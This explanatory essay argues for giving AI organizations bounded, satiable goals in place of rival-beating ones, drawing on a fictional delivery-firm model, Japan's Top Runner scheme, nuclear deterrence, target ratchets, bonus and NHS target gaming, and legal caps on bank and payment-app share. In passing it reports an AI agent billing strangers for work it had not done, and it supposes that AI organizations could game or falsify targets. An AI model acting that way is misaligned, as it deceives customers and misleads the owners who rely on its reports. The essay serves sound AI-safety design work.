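# Converting relative objectives into bounded absolute objectives for AI organizations

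## What makes an objective relative, bounded or satiable?

A relative objective is a goal whose achievement depends on how others perform, such as ranking first or holding the largest share of a market. An absolute objective depends only on the organization's own results, such as the number of parcels it delivers in a week. An organization that has to beat its rivals always has a reason to expand, because the rivals can improve too, while one with a fixed target may at some point have done enough. Somebody has to write down the goal of an organization made up of AI agents, and can choose which kind to write.

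An AI organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which many cooperating AI agents do most of the work and make most of the decisions. An agent is an AI model that acts toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as email or a web browser. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which agents take on different roles, communicate and share a common goal. This definition excludes systems whose agents compete with one another, though organizations can still compete with other organizations. On 12 tasks for a consultancy and a software team, such groups scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics than a single agent built on the same model. Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model behaves this way, but the result is a reason to choose the business goal carefully.

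Few firms are run entirely by AI, and those that exist are small. In 2025 Anthropic's *Project Vend* put one model in charge of an automated store in the company's office for about a month. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that test, has since moved on to shops and cafés. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics, and human staff for the physical work. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a network of agents that operates three small online businesses while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. One business had more than doubled its monthly revenue by November 2026, another's was still about 3 percent below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge.

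Most of the evidence on what objectives do to organizations comes from human institutions and from simulations, and how far the human evidence applies to AI organizations is unsettled. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) offers one encouraging case, a multi-agent system that borrows the separation of duties from human institutions and enforces it by controlling which agent can see what. Its checking agent classified 52 percent of the documents it reviewed as fabricated, and those went back for revision. This result is about documents rather than markets. A sensible rule of thumb is to trust human evidence where it follows from the arithmetic of a goal (two firms cannot both be first, whoever runs them) and to trust it less where it depends on managers' fatigue or career worries.

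### Five delivery firms

Take five delivery firms in one city, each of them an AI organization. The number of parcels that firm $i$ delivers in a week, in thousands, is

$$X_i = 100 + C + e_i$$

The 100 is the firm's capacity, which it can raise by adding vans or agents. The common shock $C$ is an event outside anyone's control, such as a snowstorm or a holiday rush, that moves all competitors' results together. Own noise $e_i$ is luck that affects only one firm's results, such as a sorting machine breaking down. Both follow a bell curve around zero, independently, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a swing) of 10 for the common shock and 5 for own noise. The firms and the numbers are fictional.

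Three more terms describe the goals that an owner might give such a firm. A bounded objective has a payoff that cannot rise above a fixed maximum. A satiable objective has a reachable state in which more effort or resources bring no further gain. A jointly satiable objective is one that all competing organizations can meet at the same time. With $A_i$ for the average of the other four firms' deliveries, four possible goals look like this:

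| Goal | Payoff to firm $i$ | Relative | Bounded | Satiable | Jointly satiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 1 if $X_i$ is above every rival's deliveries, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Beat the average | $X_i - A_i$ | yes | no | no | no |
| At least 95 | 1 if $X_i \geq 95$, otherwise 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| No more than 5 behind the others' average | 1 if $X_i \geq A_i - 5$, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | if the rivals stop too | yes |

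"Beat the average" is listed as a margin because a bonus for every parcel above the average would grow with the margin. An owner could instead award 1 for any positive margin and 0 otherwise, which would make the goal bounded and change nothing else in its row.

An objective is jointly satiable if every firm can meet it at the same time. Five firms can all deliver at least 95,000 parcels a week, and with the numbers above they do so in about 47 percent of weeks. They can never all beat the average, because the five margins $X_i - A_i$ always add up to zero. Joint satiability also depends on the firms' environment. Five firms delivering 95,000 parcels each need customers for 475,000, so in a city that ships only 450,000, the firms would have to compete to meet the same absolute goal.

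### Why a ceiling is not a stopping point

A goal of maximizing market share is bounded, because share cannot exceed 100 percent, but it is not satiable, because a firm cannot reach 100 percent while any rival still delivers parcels. If five firms each deliver 100 parcels, each has a 20 percent share. A firm that doubles its deliveries while the others stay the same has 200 out of 600, or 33 percent, and at ten times its original size it has 71 percent. Even holding a share requires a firm to grow as fast as its rivals for as long as they keep growing. If the four rivals grow to 110 each, a firm that stays at 100 falls to 18.5 percent.

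An objective based on rank works the same way. With equal capacities, each firm comes first in 20 percent of weeks. If one firm alone raises its capacity from 100 to 110, it comes first in about 79 percent. Once the other four have done the same, each firm is back at 20 percent with a bigger fleet to pay for, and the next increase is worth just as much as the last. The objective sets no stopping point, though the cost of adding capacity may eventually end the race.

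A bounded goal can fail to satiate even when it doesn't depend on rivals. For example, the payoff $1 - \exp(-X_i/100)$, with $X_i$ in thousands of parcels, is absolute and never exceeds 1, but each extra parcel still raises it slightly. It is 0.63 at 100,000 parcels, 0.86 at 200,000 and 0.95 at 300,000.

Uncertainty has a similar effect and is harder to remove by design. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) shows that more power can still be worth having for an agent whose utilities are confined to the range from 0 to 1. Power here means the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If extra resources widen that set in every direction, an agent that maximizes expected utility can always move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it prefers having them (unless it is indifferent between all outcomes).

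"At least 95" is open to this problem. A firm with capacity for 100,000 parcels meets the target in 67 percent of weeks. At 110,000 it does so in 91 percent, at 120,000 in 98.7 percent and at 130,000 in 99.9 percent. The gain from expanding shrinks fast but never quite reaches zero, and no rival can restore it. If each extra 10,000 parcels of capacity costs as much as 5 percentage points of success are worth, the firm stops at 120,000. This fits Tarsney's exception that power is least tempting where the agent's prospects without it are already very good, or where seeking it has large drawbacks.

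The "yes" for this goal in the table therefore refers to results. After the 95,000th parcel of the week, the firm has nothing more to gain that week, whatever its rivals do. Under "largest share", a firm never reaches such a point, because a rival may still overtake it before the week closes. "No more than 5 behind" is a mixed case. A rival can still pull away, so whether a firm can rest depends on whether the others have stopped. But all five firms can stop if they are level, because they all meet the goal and none gains by delivering more. Under "largest share", at least four of the five always have a reason to go on, so the leader does too.

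An organization's goals must also be satiable when taken together. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, gives the example of a person who needs only so much oxygen but would go on improving the world indefinitely. The two preferences combined are insatiable. Similarly, a delivery firm instructed to reach 95 and then earn as much as it can has an insatiable goal, even though its instructions include a threshold.

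Leaving rivals out of the goal does not help by itself either, since an absolute goal such as "make as much money as possible" has no ceiling. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each received that directive, 300 dollars and a computer for 72 hours. They brought in no revenue. One billed strangers 12,431 dollars for work it had not done, and almost all of them chose to sleep through most of the test. These were single agents rather than organizations, and the results are better evidence of immaturity than of any drive to expand.

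### Why convert a goal, and what comparison is good for

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a decision-maker, known as a satisficer, who looks for an option that meets an aspiration level instead of the best option there is. Simon used payoffs of 1 and 0, as in the table above. Someone selling a house, for example, might count anything over 15,000 dollars as satisfactory. The paper uses almost the same form for chess positions, with values for win, draw and lose. A goal with a simple payoff can therefore still be hard to finish, depending on whether the 1 requires getting a certain price or beating an opponent.

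*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) analyzes a learning rule that illustrates the difference. The agent weighs each option by how often it has tried that option and how far the average result lies above or below a target. Once an option exceeds the target, the agent stays with it. If the target is out of reach, the agent keeps exploring. First place is such a target for four out of five firms in any given week.

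Simon's satisficer, however, stops searching because further thought takes too much computation. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), presents satisficing models as a way to get good enough decisions with a reasonable amount of computation. This reason to stop is weaker for an organization that can search easily.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) quotes the economist Frank Knight's 1933 observation that the possibility of monopoly gain is an incentive to "continuous and unlimited expansion of the firm". Human firms do not expand without limit. Economists since the 1930s have argued that this is because knowledge is hard to pass on, employees have aims of their own, and bureaucracy accumulates. *An Economy of AI Agents* suggests that these obstacles are intrinsic to humans but not to AI.

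Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn the thought into a model. In their worked example output per worker peaks at a firm size of

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1 - y} - 1$$

where $y$ measures how well the members coordinate. At $y = 0.75$ the best size is 6 workers, and at 0.97 the formula gives about 57. Above 1 there is no best size, and a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues offer this as a scenario and not a forecast. Current AI is nowhere near it by their account: they cite benchmarks on which multi-agent systems failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks.

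A designer who expects this brake to weaken can put the stop into the goal instead. The goal can be a threshold, a fixed level of the organization's own performance that counts as enough. It can also include a share cap, which limits the organization's fraction of a market, or a size cap, which limits its own size, for example its total assets. Or the designer can keep the relative target and add a stopping rule, a condition that ends the contest when met, such as "no more than 5 behind". In each case the designer hopes that an organization that has reached its goal will have no use for more resources or its rivals' customers. Whether the agents adopt the goal the designer wrote is a separate question, which later experiments bear on. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses the reverse approach, in which developers give an AI something it already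 wants, such as a high score from a grader, and does not present satiation as a safety measure that scales indefinitely.

A designer who drops the comparison mostly loses information. If a storm lowers every firm's weekly result by 15, all five firms score near 85 and most likely miss the target of 95, including one that coped unusually well. In a boom week, a badly run firm can exceed 95 without trying. Relative evaluation means judging performance against that of peers, whether or not beating them is the goal. It cancels such shocks because $C$ is the same in every firm's result and drops out of $X_i - A_i$. An owner can use it without setting up a contest. A peer index adjusts a firm's target by its competitors' average results, and an outside index adjusts it by conditions that no competitor controls, such as snowfall. Comparison also helps an owner who does not know what a reasonable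 target is. Whoever chose 95 may have chosen badly, but the results of four other firms on the same streets show roughly what was achievable that week.

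## How can a fixed performance threshold replace the aim of beating rivals?

An owner can use rivals' results once to set a fixed target, so the organization doesn't have to chase its rivals as they improve. In the delivery example, all five firms could get three years to reach the best firm's average over the past year. All five can succeed, and no firm can move the target by improving. The target can also be based on what the task requires or on the organization's own past results.

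### A rival's level, frozen at a date

Japan has set energy standards for cars and appliances this way since the end of the 1990s. Officials find the most efficient product on the market in a category such as refrigerators, allow for some technical progress, and set a standard that manufacturers must reach by a target year. *Top Runner Program* (2015), a guide to the scheme, compares it with two alternatives. The most common one worldwide is a minimum that every product must meet, and regulators who use it can spend years working out what is economically fair. Japan's own earlier standards were averages based on information from manufacturers, which gave manufacturers a lot of influence over their own targets. Starting from a product already on sale is quicker because nobody can argue that it is impossible to make.

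Officials set the 2010 standard for small air conditioners 3 to 4 percent above the best models of 2005, according to the International Energy Agency's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*. Manufacturers get 3 to 11 years to comply, with an average of 5.6, the appliance-efficiency site bigEE reports. The standard applies to the average of everything a manufacturer ships in the category, so individual models can fall below it. If the standard is 100, a firm that sells 600 units rated 110 and 400 units rated 85 averages 100 and passes. If a firm falls short, the government can publish its name and eventually fine it.

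Kim (2025), in *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*, lists how much efficiency improved in several categories, next to what officials had expected:

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.9% | 72.5% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Vending machines | 2005–2012 | 33.9% | 48.8% |
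| Televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Small air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

Air conditioners did not exceed expectations, although Kim writes that every category did. Cars went 48.8 percent farther on a liter of fuel, which means they used only about 33 percent less fuel for the same trip. The table also compares results with a forecast, and nobody knows how much manufacturers would have improved without the standards. It is therefore good evidence that a whole industry can catch up with its leader, but weaker evidence that the standards caused it to.

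Most categories far exceeded officials' expectations, which is good for energy use but a warning for anyone who wants a threshold to work as a stopping point. A refrigerator maker in Japan still competes for customers after it meets the standard.

The threshold is also fixed only temporarily. The United Nations' *Top Runner Program* describes a cycle in which officials regularly test the products on sale and make the best one the new baseline. Companies then build better models to compete, which raises the next baseline. A manufacturer can rest between rounds, but over several rounds it has to keep up with whoever is best. To keep the goal satiable, an owner has to leave the threshold unchanged, or change it only for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as a change in what customers need.

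Luck plays little part when engineers measure a refrigerator in a laboratory, but the best delivery firm in any one week probably had a lucky week. With five equal firms and own noise of 5, the top result is on average 5.8 above the result expected from the winner's capacity. If the owner fixes the target at the top result of one ordinary week, it will be about 105.8, and firms just like the winner will reach it in only 30 percent of weeks. Using a year's average mostly removes this problem.

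### What the task needs

Sometimes the task itself determines the threshold. If a delivery firm's customers hand over 95,000 parcels a week, delivering 95,000 is enough. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, looked for a similar threshold for nuclear weapons when the Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, adviser William Kaufmann recalls McNamara repeatedly asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" Aiming for nuclear superiority could not set a ceiling, since the Soviet Union could build missiles too.

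McNamara's criterion, called assured destruction, was that the United States needed enough weapons to absorb a surprise Soviet attack and still destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of its industry. Two of his aides, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later described this level as McNamara's judgment, which Presidents Kennedy and Johnson accepted and Congress did not dispute. Unlike superiority, this goal is jointly satiable, meaning that both countries can meet it at the same time.

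Leitenberg (2026) explains why planners could calculate such a number at all. Cities and factories do not move, so the list of targets stays more or less constant, and without active defenses it is not hard to work out how many weapons have to arrive. If that number is $K$, and a fraction $s$ of the force survives the first strike and gets through, the country needs

$$N = \frac{K}{s}$$

weapons. With invented figures, if $K$ is 400 and half the force gets through, 800 weapons are enough. If the rival's missiles then become accurate enough to cut $s$ to a quarter, the same goal requires 1,600. The rival has no influence on $K$ but a great deal on $s$, so the ceiling holds only while neither side gets much better at destroying the other's weapons or shooting them down.

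Caution also raises the number. In the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara told planners to assume the "worst plausible case" about an attacker's capabilities and intentions. This means using a low $s$ in the formula, and someone can always imagine a worse case that would justify a lower one.

The percentages were not firm either. Payne's critique of the doctrine, *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting* (2023), quotes an early version with 30 percent of the population, 50 percent of industry and 150 cities. In 1964 McNamara spoke of 25 percent of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. The final population figure was lower than both, and the final industry figure was no higher than either. Nobody had measured how much destruction deters a government, so little kept the figures from changing.

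It is unclear how much the criterion restrained the missile force. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, doubted that calculation had settled the force's size. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), he says that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find that number acceptably large, and could not have shown that the country needed so many. The Air Force wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000. The operational war plan did not change. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* concludes that assured destruction never went into effect, but gave people who wanted to limit the forces a rallying point. McNamara used the figures publicly in annual statements to Congress, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

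On this evidence, the threshold worked as an argument in budget debates but did not change the orders given to the people who would have fired the missiles. It was still useful because under assured destruction, anyone who wanted another missile had to show that the existing ones could not meet the threshold, whereas under a goal of superiority every new Soviet missile was a reason for another American one.

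### The organization's own past

The easiest number to find for a threshold is last year's result. Using it creates the ratchet effect, in which good results raise the next target, so people who expect this have a reason to hold back. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes setting targets from current performance as almost universal in economic planning, and models an enterprise that weighs a reward now against harder targets later.

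A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an owner pays a delivery firm an amount $b$ for every parcel above target, and each year moves the target a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from its old level to the latest result. One more parcel this year earns $b$. It also raises next year's target by $\lambda$, the following year's by $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and so on, and each increase costs the firm money. At a yearly interest rate of $r$, the parcel is worth

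$$b \cdot \frac{r}{r + \lambda}$$

in total. If the target moves halfway to the result each year and the interest rate is 10 percent, the firm keeps one sixth of $b$. With a capped payoff it keeps less than nothing, since a parcel above the target earns no money now and makes every later target harder. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote the economist Alec Nove on how Soviet managers handled this: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

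Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, estimated the cost at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of the company's sales operation set their salespeople's monthly goals as they saw fit. Some raised the goal after every good month and others hardly did. Then the company moved everyone to a single formula:

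$$\text{Goal}_t = 0.25\,S_{t-1} + 0.15\,S_{t-2} + 0.10\,S_{t-3} + 0.50\,S_{t-12}$$

where $S$ is a person's sales in an earlier month. For some people this meant more ratcheting than before and for others less, which let Bojilov and colleagues compare them. When ratcheting fell by one standard deviation, sales rose by 19 percent on average. Removing it entirely would have raised sales by an estimated 34 to 39 percent, though they regard this as an upper bound, because the company would have to promise credibly never to look at past sales again.

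The new formula is itself a ratchet. Its weights add up to 1, so each additional case of beer sold this month adds one case in total to the following year's goals. In half a million daily sales records from after the change, salespeople slowed down as they approached the month's goal. Between 80 and 90 percent of the goal, they sold 8.3 percent less per day than earlier in the month. They sold 18.1 percent less just past the goal and 27 percent less beyond 120 percent of it. The commission stops rising at 125 percent of the goal, which may explain some of the slowdown at the highest sales levels, but it is a poor explanation for the slowdown before the goal, where the commission is still rising.

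A sales director sees slowing down at the goal as lost revenue, but it is the intended behavior for an owner who wants the organization to stop when it has done enough. The ratchet is harmful because it leads people to hide how much they can do, which leaves the owner with a record that is useless for choosing the next target.

The ratchet effect is not universal. *The Ratchet Effect* reports on nine annual surveys of senior managers from 2011 to 2019. Their targets rose after good years, but managers who had performed well found the next year's target easier, the opposite of what the effect predicts. This was especially true where the company could credibly commit for the long term. If a company raises a target by less than the manager has improved, the manager is still better off.

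It is an open question whether AI agents would hold back to keep next year's target low. An agent that cares only about its current task has no reason to, but then nothing slows the target's rise. An organization that must beat last year's result by 5 percent every year goes from 95 to about 155 in ten years, and it never finishes, even though it competes only with its own past results. The owner can avoid both problems by promising not to change the target and keeping that promise, but then last year's result is only a starting point, and the number needs some other justification.

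### A step or a capped line

Once the threshold $T$ is set, the owner has to decide how to reward results below it. A step reward, such as one for "at least 95", gives 1 if the result $X$ reaches $T$ and nothing otherwise. A capped linear reward gives $\min(X, T)$, so each parcel adds to the reward until the firm reaches $T$, and further parcels add nothing. The two give a struggling firm quite different incentives.

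Take a firm that has had a bad month and has to choose a plan for next week. The safe plan delivers 90,000 parcels on average with a standard deviation of 5,000. The gamble, which relies on an untested routing system, averages only 85,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected payoff of the capped line is

$$T - \sigma\,[\,d\,\Phi(d) + \varphi(d)\,], \qquad d = \frac{T - \mu}{\sigma}$$

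where $\Phi(d)$ is the chance that a standard bell curve comes out below $d$ and $\varphi(d)$ is its height at $d$. With $T = 95$, and a third plan added for comparison, the results are:

| Plan | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 95 | Expected payoff of the capped line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90 | 5 | 16% | 89.6 |
| Gamble | 85 | 20 | 31% | 81.0 |
| Bold | 100 | 20 | 60% | 89.3 |

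Under the step, the gamble scores almost twice as high as the safe plan, although it delivers 5,000 fewer parcels on average. A week with 94,000 parcels gets the same score as a week with 40,000, so the firm loses nothing extra when the gamble goes badly wrong. The capped line lowers the score for every missing parcel, and the safe plan scores 8.6 higher than the gamble.

A firm comfortably above the threshold has something to lose, so even the step makes it cautious. The step therefore encourages risk-taking in the organizations that are doing badly, which is probably where an owner would least want it.

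The capped line also has a drawback. The bold plan delivers 10,000 more parcels a week than the safe one on average, but it scores slightly lower under the capped line because output above $T$ adds nothing to the score, while shortfalls count in full. An owner who wants those extra parcels has set $T$ too low. The step is also right for some tasks. If a bridge that is 94 percent finished is no more useful than one that is 40 percent finished, the owner should want the gamble.

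Under either shape, firms still have the reason to add capacity that the previous section described, but each expansion helps less. Weekly results for the firms in that section vary by about 11,000 parcels in total, and their average shortfall below 95,000 is 2,400 parcels a week at a capacity of 100,000, 470 at 110,000 and 50 at 120,000. The first expansion therefore cuts the shortfall by over 1,900 parcels a week and the second by about 420, and at some point another van costs more than the reduction is worth. A snowstorm can still make every firm miss the target, and a cautious agent may still stockpile to make success more certain.

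### What people do at a threshold

Annual bonuses for executives have often been capped lines, and they show what can go wrong. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, studied 94 of the largest US industrial companies over 1,527 company-years, 447 of them under a plan with a cap. The typical plan put money into a bonus pool according to

$$B = p \cdot \min\{U,\ \max(E - L,\ 0)\}$$

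where $E$ is the year's earnings, $L$ the level at which bonuses begin, $U$ the most that can count above that level, and $p$ a percentage. Standard Oil of California, for example, set aside 2 percent of the income that exceeded 6 percent of its capital investment.

Managers cannot easily change how much cash comes in, but they have some freedom over which year they report it as income, for instance by delaying a delivery past the end of December. Healy predicted that a manager already over the cap would push income into the next year, where it might still earn a bonus. To test this, Healy sorted the company-years over the cap into ten groups by cash flow and compared each group with companies that had similar cash flow and no cap. In nine of the ten comparisons, the capped companies reported less income relative to their cash flow. When the cap was out of reach, they reported more in nine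 of ten comparisons.

A delivery firm whose payoff is capped each week could gain by recording parcels in the wrong week. Suppose it earns one point per parcel, up to 95 points a week, and delivers 110 parcels one week and 80 the next. It earns 95 plus 80, or 175 points. If it records 15 of the first week's parcels in the second week, it earns 95 twice, or 190. Those 15 parcels add nothing in the first week because the firm has already reached the cap, but they raise its payoff in the second. The owner can remove this incentive by setting a single two-week cap of 190, but the firm could then shift parcels from one fortnight to the next.

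Later researchers have not agreed on how common this is. Healy acknowledges a weakness in the measure. A sudden rise in demand empties the warehouse and brings in cash, which looks much like deferred income in the accounts. Holthausen et al. (1995), in *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings*, had confidential data on individual executives' plans and also found that managers pushed income down at the cap. They did not confirm Healy's other finding, that managers with no hope of a bonus make a bad year look worse to help the next one, and attributed it to Healy's method.

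Ma and Olson (2026), in the draft *Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, reach almost the reverse conclusion. They look at changes that companies make to their estimated tax rate in the fourth quarter, one of the last chances to adjust the year's profit. They find that managers reduced profit further when it was below the threshold, but did not defer it when it was above the cap. Their most useful result is that managers inflated profits almost only under plans that pay a lump sum at the threshold, and mostly when they would otherwise have fallen just short. Managers did little of this under plans whose payouts start at zero and rise gradually. The sample is small, but the result fits the arithmetic of stepped and linear payoffs, and it is a second reason to prefer the linear one.

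*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a rating system for English hospitals and ambulance services. From 2001, the government gave each local health organization, called a trust, an annual rating of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on a few key targets. The government published the ratings, and managers who did badly risked losing their jobs.

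One target required ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" the recorded times. When times are recorded accurately, the number of responses falls unevenly as the minutes go up. In these trusts, the graph had a spike at 8 minutes and a gap just after, which suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. Trusts also classified very different shares of emergency calls as life-threatening, from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Some reportedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where it is easier to arrive within 8 minutes.

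Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood report that some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were sure of meeting the limit, while others brought in extra staff for the period being measured. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours of admission, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and call them beds. In the worst case they describe, an eye clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

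Bevan and Hood also object that thresholds pull everyone's performance toward the target. A trust that does better than the target has no reason to keep doing so, and the ambulance services did seem to aim for 75 percent and no more. But a satiable objective is meant to make an organization do enough and then stop, so this objection may not count against using one here. The eye clinic also did enough by the official measure, but only by taking care away from patients whom the measure left out. An AI organization could do the same, and could also falsify its results, as the false bills in Bottleneck Labs' test suggest.

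### Whether the English targets worked anyway

The target for ambulance trusts to reach 75 percent of urgent calls in time had existed since 1996, but for years it had little effect. In 1999–2000, some trusts reached only 40 percent in time. In 2002–03 the same target became a key part of the star ratings, and by the end of that year the worst trust had reached nearly 70 percent. Missing the target now had consequences, which seem to have produced both the improvement and much of the cheating.

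Hospital waiting times offer a better comparison, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings. Official figures show that by March 2003 hardly anyone in England had been waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment. The share of the waiting list that had waited that long was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, had "no doubt" that the approach worked and wrote that waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily".

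Some of the reported improvement may not have been real. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three and reporting errors at 19. Deliberate misreporting at three trusts could hardly account for a gap of 10 to 22 percentage points, although spot checks don't catch everything. For emergency departments, patient surveys provide a separate check that hospital managers could not edit. According to official figures, 96 percent of patients waited no more than four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had, up from 69 percent two years earlier. The surveys therefore show an improvement, but a smaller success than the official figures do.

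Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets because the alternatives also have problems. They suggested auditing the data, sending inspectors on random visits, and leaving managers unsure of exactly what would count, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not what speed triggers it. That uncertainty is risky for an organization that is supposed to stop once it reaches its target. A delivery firm that knows only that its target is between 90 and 110 will build enough capacity for 110. If the target is 95, it makes more sense to publish that number and keep secret the weeks in which an auditor will recount the parcels.

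## Do legal caps on market share or size make a firm stop growing?

Legal caps usually don't make a firm stop growing. A law can block one way of growing, and the US central bank held one large bank to a fixed size for seven years, but a legal cap doesn't weaken the firm's wish to grow. The examples below come from human-run banks and payment companies. They matter for AI organizations because an owner who worries about growth could impose a limit on the organization without changing its goal.

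### Limits on buying other banks

The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 let US banks merge across state lines but limited how large they could become by doing so. Under the U.S. Code, a regulator may not approve an interstate merger if the combined bank would hold more than 10 percent of all deposits at federally insured US banks and savings institutions. A 30 percent limit applies within a state where the merging banks both already have branches, so a bank entering a state for the first time is exempt. Deposits held by affiliated banks count toward both limits, so splitting a bank into several subsidiaries doesn't avoid them. The Code also applies these percentages when holding companies, the parent firms that own most large banks, buy a bank in another state.

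These limits take effect only when a bank applies to merge. A bank that attracts deposits by opening branches or paying better interest files no such application, so the limits don't restrict its growth. Irum and Gull (2021) reported that deposits at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, grew by 17.9 percent in the year to June 2021, or roughly 305 billion dollars, to reach 2.011 trillion dollars. In June 2024 the bank held 11.54 percent of US deposits, according to S&P Global. This share was legal even though it exceeded the 10 percent limit.

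JPMorgan also bought most of First Republic, a Californian bank, from the government's deposit insurer when it failed in May 2023, even though JPMorgan was above the limit. The law lets regulators waive both percentage limits when a bank has failed or is in danger of failing. The exception is reasonable, because a very large bank may be the only buyer able to take over a failed one in a weekend. But it also lets the biggest banks get bigger in a crisis, when their competitors are weakest.

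After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress added a limit based on liabilities instead of deposits. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars a financial company from merging with or buying another company if the result would have more than 10 percent of the liabilities of all financial companies. "Liabilities" has a special meaning here. The U.S. Code defines a US company's liabilities as

$$L = \text{risk-weighted assets} - \text{regulatory capital}$$

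Risk weights make a dollar of risky lending count for more than a dollar of safe lending. Regulatory capital is, roughly, the owners' money available to absorb losses. Suppose a bank has 1.5 trillion dollars of ordinary business loans, which count in full, 500 billion in US government bonds, which count as zero, and 200 billion in capital. Its liabilities for this purpose are 1.5 trillion minus 200 billion, or 1.3 trillion dollars. It could double its government bonds without getting any closer to the limit.

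The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes the industry-wide total every year. Govly's *Federal Reserve System Notice* (2026) gives it as $23.848 trillion for July 2026 to June 2027, which puts the limit at about $2.385 trillion. The statute covers only mergers and acquisitions, although PolicyRisk's *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion* (2026) describes it as a ban on merging "or growing" past that amount. The Federal Reserve can also give written consent for a deal that exceeds the limit if the company being bought is a failing bank, the deposit insurer is assisting the deal, or the purchase would enlarge the buyer only slightly.

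Regulators concentrate on mergers partly because a merger is a single event for which the firm has to ask permission beforehand. Growth from within comes from millions of small decisions by staff and customers. To limit it, somebody has to measure it continually and decide which customers to turn away. A ban on acquisitions would probably restrain an AI organization even less than it restrains a bank, because an organization that can expand by running more copies of its agents has less need to buy a rival for its staff.

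### A cap that reaches growth from within

India has tried to cap the growth of payment apps, even when they grow without buying other companies. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people pay from their bank accounts through an app, and two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle most of the payments. In November 2020 the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the system, announced that no third-party app could handle more than 30 percent of transactions.

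NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) defines the share as

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{the app's transactions over the last three months}}{\text{all UPI transactions over the same three months}}$$

The cap applies to the number of payments, regardless of their value, so buying a cup of tea counts as much as paying a month's rent. Each payment counts toward the payer's app. Share is measured over three months to smooth out brief surges. If total volume is steady and an app has shares of 28, 29 and 32 percent in three successive months, its measured share is 29.7 percent, which is under the cap.

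Restrictions tighten as an app approaches the limit. At 25 percent, NPCI sends an alert that the app's provider must acknowledge. Above 27 percent, the provider must show what it is doing to stay under the cap, such as cutting back on promotions and cashback. Above 30 percent, it must stop signing up new users. NPCI can grant an exemption of up to six months, during which the provider may sign up at most half its usual number of new users. Existing users can keep using the app without limit.

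NPCI expects the share of an app that has stopped signing people up to fall by itself. How long that takes depends mostly on how fast everyone else grows. If an app with share $s$ handles the same number of payments every month while the whole market grows at a yearly rate $g$, it reaches 30 percent after

$$t = \frac{\ln(s / 0.30)}{\ln(1 + g)}$$

years. UPI handled 16.73 billion transactions in December 2024, according to LatestLY, and 24.07 billion in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *India's UPI Logs More Than 24 Billion Transactions for a Second Month* (2026). That is growth of about 23 percent a year. PhonePe had 45.1 percent of transactions in October 2026, so it would need about two years. Google Pay, at 31.9 percent, would need less than four months.

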